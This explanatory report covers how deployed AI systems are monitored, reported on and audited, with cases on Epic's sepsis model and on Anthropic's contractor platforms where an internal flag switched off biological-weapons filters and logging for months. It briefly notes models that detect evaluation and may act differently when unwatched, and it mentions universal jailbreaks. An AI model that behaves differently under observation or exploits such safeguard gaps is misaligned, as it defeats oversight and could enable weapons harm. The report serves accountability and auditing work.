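# Failures to monitor and report on deployed AI systems, and how audits could check for them

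## What monitoring, reporting and auditing mean, and why they are expected

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing information about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves once it is in use and what effects it has. Companies that build or run such systems monitor them to find faults that their tests missed and to catch misuse, and some are now legally required to do so. Reporting and auditing both depend on monitoring. Reporting means telling someone outside the team that runs the system, such as an affected customer or a public authority, that something has gone wrong. Auditing means examining evidence against a stated standard and recording a conclusion. In an audit of monitoring, the evidence is mostly logs, alerts and the decisions staff made about them.

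Other industries have long monitored their products after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration follows the effects of medicines across the population, and transport safety boards investigate accidents. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argued that AI needs something similar. They cautioned that accident investigation has cut transport deaths sharply only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best where a standard corrective action follows the report. When they wrote, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes. Earlier that month, the European Union had adopted its AI Act, which requires reports of some serious events. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

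### From release to incident report

For example, a company might train a language model and sell access to it. A pharmacy chain might then connect the model to its list of medicines and put an assistant on its website to answer questions about doses. The company that built the model is the developer (EU law calls it the "provider"), and the pharmacy chain, which uses the system in its own service, is the deployer. One organisation can be both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

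Monitoring, reporting and auditing all start with logging. For each exchange, the system stores the question, the answer, the time, the model version and any tool the assistant used, such as a lookup in the medicines list. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how companies and regulators handle AI failures, proposes also keeping records of the organisation around the system: design changes after release, the safeguards in force, and how staff approve or escalate a decision. An investigator who has only the chat logs can see what the assistant answered but will struggle to work out why nobody stopped it.

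Automated screening covers far more material than people could read, and large developers do it in layers. Fast classifiers, which are programs that recognise a type of content, check questions and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers then check whatever the fast ones flagged. Developers also periodically review the pooled logs for failures that the live checks may not be able to detect.

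Staff then triage the alerts, deciding whether each one is real and how serious it is. A sensitive screen produces more alerts than staff can read, but making it less sensitive lets incidents through. Screening also misses many incidents entirely. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

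Escalation means passing a confirmed case to someone with the authority to act on it. That person may decide to give notice, which means telling the affected people, the other companies involved or the authorities. Correction means changing the system, restricting it or switching it off, and then checking that this worked.

Suppose that on 3 March an update corrupts part of the medicines list, and the assistant recommends too high a dose to several customers. The chain finds the errors in its weekly log review on 10 March, a pharmacist confirms them the same day, and the chain writes to the customers and the developer on 14 March. The detection delay, which runs from the event until the responsible company learns of it, is seven days. The notification delay, which runs from then until the company tells the affected party or the authority, is four days. Better screening would shorten the detection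 delay but not the notification delay, which depends on how quickly people act once they know.

If a customer took the dose and fell ill, this was an incident, an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm or breaches a limit set for it. If someone at the counter caught the error before the customer took any pills, it was a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system does so for AI. Most legal definitions of a reportable incident are narrower, covering mainly serious harm that has already happened.

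The chain might also offer its assistant by telephone but screen only the website. Coverage is the share of a system's actual use that monitoring and safeguards reach. If half of the assistant's use were by telephone, coverage would be half, however well the chain screened the website.

The pharmacy assistant is a public release. Developers also use their own models inside the company for research, testing or writing software, whether or not they later release them. This is called internal deployment. There are no customers to complain when something goes wrong, so only the developer can detect it, and the developer's monitoring can be incomplete. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI systems, notes that a first scan by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, missed one of four incidents, and that the company's offline monitoring does not cover all internal use.

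In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine the evidence, preferably staff who do not run the system. In a third-party audit, an organisation independent of the company does this. The auditors may check the company against a law, a contract or a promise it has made. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models (US state laws define them by computing power). They publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit severe risks, and an auditor can check whether a developer follows its framework.

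### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test a model before they release it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), gives several reasons why these tests are incomplete. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Developers build models into larger systems with their own tools and data, and common benchmarks do not measure the whole system. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

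The document is based on qualitative research. The center held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants in all: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The staff also reviewed published work, starting from 23 papers and following citations until they had 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This analysis produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

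| Category | Question it answers | Examples of what is missing or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to compare outputs with; spotting gradual decline |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Piecing together logs from many separate components |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Research on how users and systems influence each other |
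| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and directives? | Tracking breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit; incident records that capture diffuse harm |

Other difficulties apply to all six. Participants complained of a lack of standards for monitoring, and several did not know what was supposed to happen after an alert, or where to report bad behaviour by a model as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Monitoring requires money and trained staff, and it can intrude on users' privacy. Competition pushes companies to release quickly. Rao and colleagues also recorded one remark that there is a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

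These are the views of people who came to a workshop on monitoring, and of papers that the staff picked as relevant to it. They are good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but not of how many companies monitor badly, which the document does not claim to measure. One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and the document leaves the question open. A workable answer is that monitoring means watching the system, usually continuously and from inside the company, while an audit checks at intervals whether anyone was watching and what they did about what they saw.

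### Who can watch, and what they cannot see

Regulations and standards generally place the main responsibility for monitoring on developers and deployers, because they hold the logs and can change or stop the system. A regulator without access to the logs or the system has to wait for a complaint or a news story to learn of a problem, and a person harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved.

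But this information is spread across several groups. Stein and Dunlop mapped it across the hosts that make a model available, the companies that build applications on it, the users, and the people its use affects. A host can know which businesses use a model. An application company can see how its customers use the product, but perhaps only the affected person can say what happened afterwards. In the pharmacy example, the developer would see many questions about doses but could not tell which answers were wrong, because the medicines list belongs to the pharmacy chain. The pharmacy chain would see the wrong answers, but it could not look inside the model or know whether the developer's other customers were having the same trouble.

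Developers often do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Rao and colleagues take this point from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness. Contractual privacy commitments to business customers may also block the sharing of activity logs, and where a developer has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it has no log to review later. A live classifier may still catch a single bad exchange, but it will miss a pattern that develops slowly over weeks.

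Monitoring is hardest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer receives no record of how that copy is used and cannot switch it off. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The duty to monitor can pass to whoever runs the copy, since they can still keep logs, but a person who downloaded the model to misuse it is unlikely to take it up.

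Deployers also miss some uses and harms. Staff may ask an AI service work questions through a personal account, which the employer doesn't record. Small harms spread across many people may not appear in any company's logs, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. It is therefore reasonable to place the duty on developers and deployers, but they need a way to share information with each other, and outsiders need a way to submit reports.

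### Two measures of the gap

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much goes unmonitored or unreported. Both began with the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures that draws largely on news coverage.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. The study selected them from a snapshot of 1,365 records, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with running a deployed system. A program searched the reports on each incident for keywords suggesting compliance with provisions in three sets of rules. One of these provisions was Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The program found no evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents. Companies' internal monitoring uncovered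 only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases exposed the other 456.

The 77.1% figure is easy to overinterpret. The paper calls these incidents "non-compliant", but many happened before the Act existed, so the Act is a standard for comparison here, not a law that someone broke. The absence of public evidence also does not prove that there was no monitoring. A journalist reporting on a faulty system has little reason to mention the company's monitoring programme, and the paper accepts that missing documentation can reflect either a real failure or only a limit of reporting. The 5% figure is also biased, because a company that finds a fault early and repairs it quietly will seldom appear in a database of news stories.

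Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on the finding that 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring provision, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the program used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident found by a company's own monitoring needed little else to count as compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the group of 24 is small and that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general. They have not yet checked the keyword coding against expert judgement.

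The second study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), examined whether companies report AI incidents to investors. Using a method fixed in advance, it matched database incidents from 2019 to 2026 to companies listed in the United States, which gave 307 incidents at 21 companies. It then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US securities regulator for the 12 months after each incident. The filings named the incident in four cases and mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation in three more. In 278 cases they contained only general language about the type of technology or the type of harm, and the language fit both in just 84 of those. In the remaining 22 cases the search found nothing related.

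The named cases tended to be those that had led to financial losses or court cases. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Companies' filings now often mention AI risks in general terms, but investors can learn almost nothing from them about actual failures. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

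This second study is more careful than the first. A full reading of every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents found no disclosure that the original search had missed. With the five companies that had the most incidents excluded, 92.5% of the remainder still had no specific disclosure. The study cannot show wrongdoing. Companies must tell investors what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and no general US duty to report AI incidents applied in the period. Many of the 307 incidents were probably too small to matter to a shareholder, and all of them were already public. The sample also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies. The result therefore provides little information about what companies told regulators or victims, but it does show that securities filings are no substitute for an incident register.

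### Why a duty to report needs a duty to look

A company can report only the problems it knows about. Making reporting compulsory is an obvious response to numbers like these, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, because they would have to report what they found.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked this out for ordinary products. In their model a firm does not know how much harm its product will do, but it can pay a cost *k* to find out. Buyers cannot tell a firm that looked and kept quiet from one that never looked. Write π(*h*) for the firm's profit when buyers know that the expected harm is *h*, and π(E(*h*)) for its profit when they have only the average to go by. If the firm must disclose what it learns, knowing is worth

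E[π(*h*)] − π(E(*h*)),

and the firm investigates only if *k* is no greater than this. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad news stays silent and earns *s*, the profit of a silent firm. Knowing is then worth

E[max(π(*h*), *s*)] − *s*.

The second quantity is at least as large, because the firm replaces its worst results with *s*, which can only raise the average. Buyers treat silence as a mildly bad sign, so *s* is no higher than π(E(*h*)). Firms therefore investigate more when they are allowed to withhold bad results. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a disclosure duty is "self-defeating" if it discourages investigation enough, since firms will have little to disclose.

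Either rule can come out better in their model, so they do not conclude that compulsory disclosure is a mistake. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all harm regardless of fault, the two rules are equivalent. They also observe that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should require disclosure as well. Real rules on how much firms must investigate are patchy. In their example, US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

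Unlike a product risk, an AI incident is an event, and the report usually goes to an authority instead of a buyer. The same incentive still applies, as an invented example shows. An incident has occurred, and the company does not yet know about it. Monitoring would find it and costs 2. Reporting it costs 5 in legal fees and lost business. If the company does not monitor, there is a 20% chance that someone else exposes the incident, which would cost the company 20. An auditor would add a 50% chance that the missing monitoring is found, with a penalty of 10.

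| What the company does | Expected cost without an audit | Expected cost with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |
| Does not look | 20% of 20 = 4 | 4 + 50% of 10 = 9 |

Without the audit, the company saves 3 by not monitoring, but with it, monitoring is cheaper by 2. The audit can have this effect without finding the incident, because it only has to make not monitoring expensive enough. Any combination of detection chance and penalty with an expected cost above 3 would do, such as a 40% chance of the same penalty. The result also holds when the incident is uncertain. If it happens with probability *q*, monitoring costs 2 + 5*q* and not monitoring costs 4*q*, so without an audit, not monitoring is cheaper at every value of *q*. The audit adds 5 to the cost of not monitoring whether or not anything went wrong, which makes monitoring cheaper at every value of *q*.

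The table leaves out a third option, which is to monitor, find the incident and not report it. If the chance and cost of exposure stay the same, this option costs 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than honest reporting. An audit that only checks whether monitoring exists would not change that cost. To deter concealment, the auditor would also have to check what happened to the findings, or the penalty for hiding a known incident would have to be well above the penalty for not knowing about it.

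There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes how firms with cyber insurance bury the findings of forensic investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to signs of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and offering safe harbours (promises of protection for those who report) or other incentives.

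Lowering the cost of reporting is another way to address the problem. In the example, if reporting cost less than 2 instead of 5, the company would choose to look and report without an audit. European aviation has partly taken this approach. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, describes how EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. These measures protect the pilot or engineer who reports, but they would do less to reduce the cost to an AI company of customers and courts learning what its product had done, which is probably the larger part of the 5.

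## Hospital prediction tools: monitoring left to the deployer

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model for about three years before a large outside study found that it predicted sepsis poorly. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning as soon as possible. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. Epic was the developer, and each hospital that switched the model on was a deployer.

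Every 15 minutes, the model used the data in a patient's electronic record to score their risk from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would receive an alert (MedCity News, 2021).

### What the outside study found

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a check of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The team reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with the patients' outcomes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

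The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, while the Michigan team measured 0.63.

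Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic developed the model with billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. An alert that comes after the antibiotics is of little use. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

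A later Michigan study supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model was right 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when the researchers used just the period before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers suspected that the model was partly picking up clinicians' own judgment, since doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics for patients they already think have sepsis.

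Epic disputed the 2021 study, telling Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before ...". On this view, checking the model was the hospital's job. This only partly answers the study. A hospital could have tuned its threshold to trade missed cases against false alarms, but that would not have raised the AUC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

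The model did catch some patients whom clinicians had been slow to treat. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* noted that 60% of the patients it missed still received antibiotics in time. That implies roughly 870 patients with sepsis did not receive timely antibiotics, and the model had flagged 183 of them, about one in five. Whether that was worth almost 7,000 flagged stays depends on how busy the staff are and how quickly they already recognise sepsis, which vary by hospital.

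### What Epic changed

Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. The new model combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients.

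*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its results were in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

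| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The third column is the best evidence in the study for local checks. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nothing in the software would have shown this. Epic also advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients without a blood count result, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without one. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from the accuracy figures.

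False alarms remain common. For every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Measured performance also depends heavily on the evaluation method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 when it counted each patient once, but 0.62 when it counted every prediction separately. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on how the researchers defined sepsis.

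By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic. Some of those using version 1 may have checked it and found that it worked well enough for their patients, since outside tests of it have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. There is no public record of how many made such a check and found this.

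### Why a model gets worse after installation

A model can lose accuracy without anyone changing it. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had dropped significantly over time. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes: covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, and concept drift, in which the relationship between the patients' data and the outcome changes.

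A new cancer ward would cause covariate shift. A study of nine hospitals found that version 1 did worse where more patients had cancer, several conditions or sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A change in how common sepsis is can by itself alter how often alerts are right. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients with 60 cases, it flags 36 correctly and 94 wrongly, so 28% of alerts are right. If cases fall to 30, it flags 18 correctly and 97 wrongly, so only 16% are right. Staff who learned to trust the alerts before the fall would be wrong to trust them as much afterwards.

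Changes in coding or practice can cause concept drift. If a hospital starts to record a diagnosis under a different code, an input that used to signal danger may disappear or come to mean something else. If doctors begin giving antibiotics earlier to everyone with a fever, an antibiotic order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis.

Alerts also change what doctors do, which makes the model harder to evaluate. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that researchers use, so the model can appear more accurate than it is. It can also appear less accurate than it is if an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, because a later review may count that alert as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. They also collected their data immediately after each site installed version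 2, so their results do not show how well it performs over several years.

As with the pharmacy assistant, neither party can see all of this alone. The hospital has the patients' outcomes and knows when its wards or codes change, while only Epic can inspect the model and compare customers.

### How many hospitals check

The best figures come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues found in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. The University of Minnesota reported that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% had evaluated them for bias, that is, whether they worked worse for some groups of patients. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than those that used their medical-records vendor's models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough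 hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found some improvement. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models (71%, 57% and 58%). Nong's figures are close to the brief's 2023 figures for all or most models (63% for accuracy and 44% for bias), so the 21-point gap between Nong's accuracy figure and the brief's 82% should not be read as one year's improvement.

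The differences between hospitals are large. The brief's breakdown for 2024 also appears to use the stricter count.

| Type of hospital | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

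These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and they reported on themselves. The survey had no questions about what a check consisted of or how often it was repeated, so a single check in the year of installation could count as monitoring. Another 18% answered that they did not know whether their models had been evaluated after launch, although the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Responsibility is also divided, with 74% of hospitals naming more than one body as accountable for evaluating models and a quarter naming four.

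### What the US regulator hears

If a hospital does not check its prediction tool, the national reporting system is unlikely to make up for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of reports on medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, and hospitals have reporting duties too. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that reporting is optional for individual health professionals and patients. The studies of this database cover AI devices that the FDA has authorised, such as imaging software and glucose meters, so they are evidence about the reporting system, not about Epic's model.

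Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often anyone uses a device, so these counts do not show that the two products were the most dangerous. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports were classed as deaths, but according to the reports themselves, neither death was related to the device.

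Better forms would fix some of this, but a database of individual events will still miss the most typical way a prediction model fails, which is to give probabilities that are wrong across many patients. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. The model may still be working properly, because it also implied a 20% chance of this outcome. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no individual case reveals it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should also report every three months on changes in training data and in the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results.

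Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for 903 authorised AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no entry in either source for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no entry in either source. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some entries. Even so, the lack of an entry is poor evidence that a device works.

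### How the EU divides the duty

The EU's AI Act requires both the provider and the deployer to monitor any system it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider must run a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the AI system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider (quoted from INNOQ's online edition of the Act). If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

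This arrangement would be clearer for a hospital than the American one, because the vendor could not leave all the checking to its customers. But it still depends heavily on the instructions for use. If they only require the hospital to check that the software is running, the hospital can follow them and learn nothing about accuracy. Six months of logs is also short for detecting gradual decline. The Michigan study used more than ten months of data, and comparing one winter with the next takes over a year.

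The duties are also some way off. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A sepsis model would probably fall under the later date. The postponement formally covers the chapter containing Article 26 but not the one containing Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 and the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 as applying to product-related systems since August 2026. The earlier date probably makes little practical difference, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter.

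The Act will cover older high-risk systems, those already on the market before the start date, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which may bring in some public hospitals. But a model can get worse because its design stays the same while the patients change. A private hospital could keep using an ageing model for years without the Act requiring either the hospital or the provider to monitor it.

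### Whether small hospitals can do it

The case for local monitoring is strong because the same model needed a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, and only the hospital knows what happened to its patients. Wong and colleagues conclude that every health system adopting version 2 should run its own evaluation.

People usually object that small hospitals lack the staff and data to check their models. These hospitals also have the greatest need for checks. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients, while better-funded ones can design and evaluate their own.

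The shortage of data is a real obstacle, and hiring an analyst would not remove it. Suppose a small hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 33 of them develop sepsis, about the same rate as in the four-system study. If the model catches a share *p* of *n* cases, the margin of error on that share is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 33, the margin of error is 17 percentage points, so after a year of monitoring the hospital would know only that its model probably catches between 43% and 77% of cases. With Michigan's 2,552 cases, the margin would be 2 points.

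Small hospitals could pool their results instead. In the four-system study, each site ran the same analysis on its own records and shared only the results, so no patient data left the site. A vendor could supply that analysis to all its customers, collect the results and warn hospitals with unusual figures. Hospitals with few patients would still have to count the alerts each week, check that laboratory results are reaching the model, and review every sepsis case that came without a warning, but these tasks need little statistics. The objection is therefore a good reason to make the vendor do more of the measuring, but not a reason for a hospital to do no monitoring.

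### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor could ask the vendor which definition of sepsis it used for each accuracy figure it publishes, which hospitals and dates the figure comes from, and how the model performs when counting only scores from before treatment. The vendor should also be able to list which version each customer uses and show what it told customers still using version 1 after version 2 had performed better.

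The hospital should be able to show who chose the alert threshold and what local data they used. The auditor could ask for monthly counts of alerts and missed cases, the date of the last accuracy check, and the decisions that followed. A small hospital could instead show that it took part in an accuracy check pooled with other hospitals. If nobody can say whether the model has been checked since launch, the auditor should record a monitoring failure, even if the model turns out to work well.

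To test whether the hospital and the vendor tell each other about faults, the auditor could pick a fault that the hospital found and look for it in the vendor's records. The auditor could then pick a fault that the vendor learned of from another customer and look for a warning about it in the hospital's files.

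## Anthropic's contractor platforms: traffic without the usual filters

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors helped train its models. These real-time classifiers block the models from helping anyone make such weapons. The gap became public on 14 August 2026 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models. Most news coverage led with something else; Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

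On a human feedback platform, people talk to a model and judge its answers, and the developer uses the results in training. Anthropic's use of models on these platforms was internal deployment because it served the company's own purposes, but the people talking to the models worked for other companies.

### What was missing

Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms from then until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model on any subject.

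The cause was a flag that marked traffic as internal. The flag presumably existed so that staff testing a model's dangerous abilities could see answers that a filter would block. But the contractors' traffic carried the flag too, and it turned off logging as well as blocking. Anthropic wrote that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw transcripts still existed, but staff who reviewed alerts would have seen no sign of them.

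In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding design with four layers of protection: control over who gets access, real-time filters, slower review afterwards, and a rapid response to new ways of defeating the filters. If a partner's work required weaker filters, closer vetting of that partner would compensate. The design is still on the page for Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026).

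On the contractor platforms, a single flag removed the filters and kept the traffic out of later review. Anthropic left vetting to the vendors that supplied the workers. Many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic wrote, using its label for people who want to make known, rather than novel, chemical or biological weapons. It acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A job as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave, would have been enough to get access without the filters.

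### What the February report had said

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, nine months into the gap, and rated the risk as very low. The report has a section on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get a model past its safeguards, but the 50,000 contractors did not need one because their traffic did not go through the usual filters.

In August the company wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. Axios reported a separate change to the misalignment rating, which Anthropic attributed to incidents in cybersecurity tests. It is hard to know how much either change means because "very low", "low" and "medium" do not seem to have strict definitions, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on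 the August document.

### What harm Anthropic found

To check for misuse, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message that a person had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading mentioned |
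| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read. A few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

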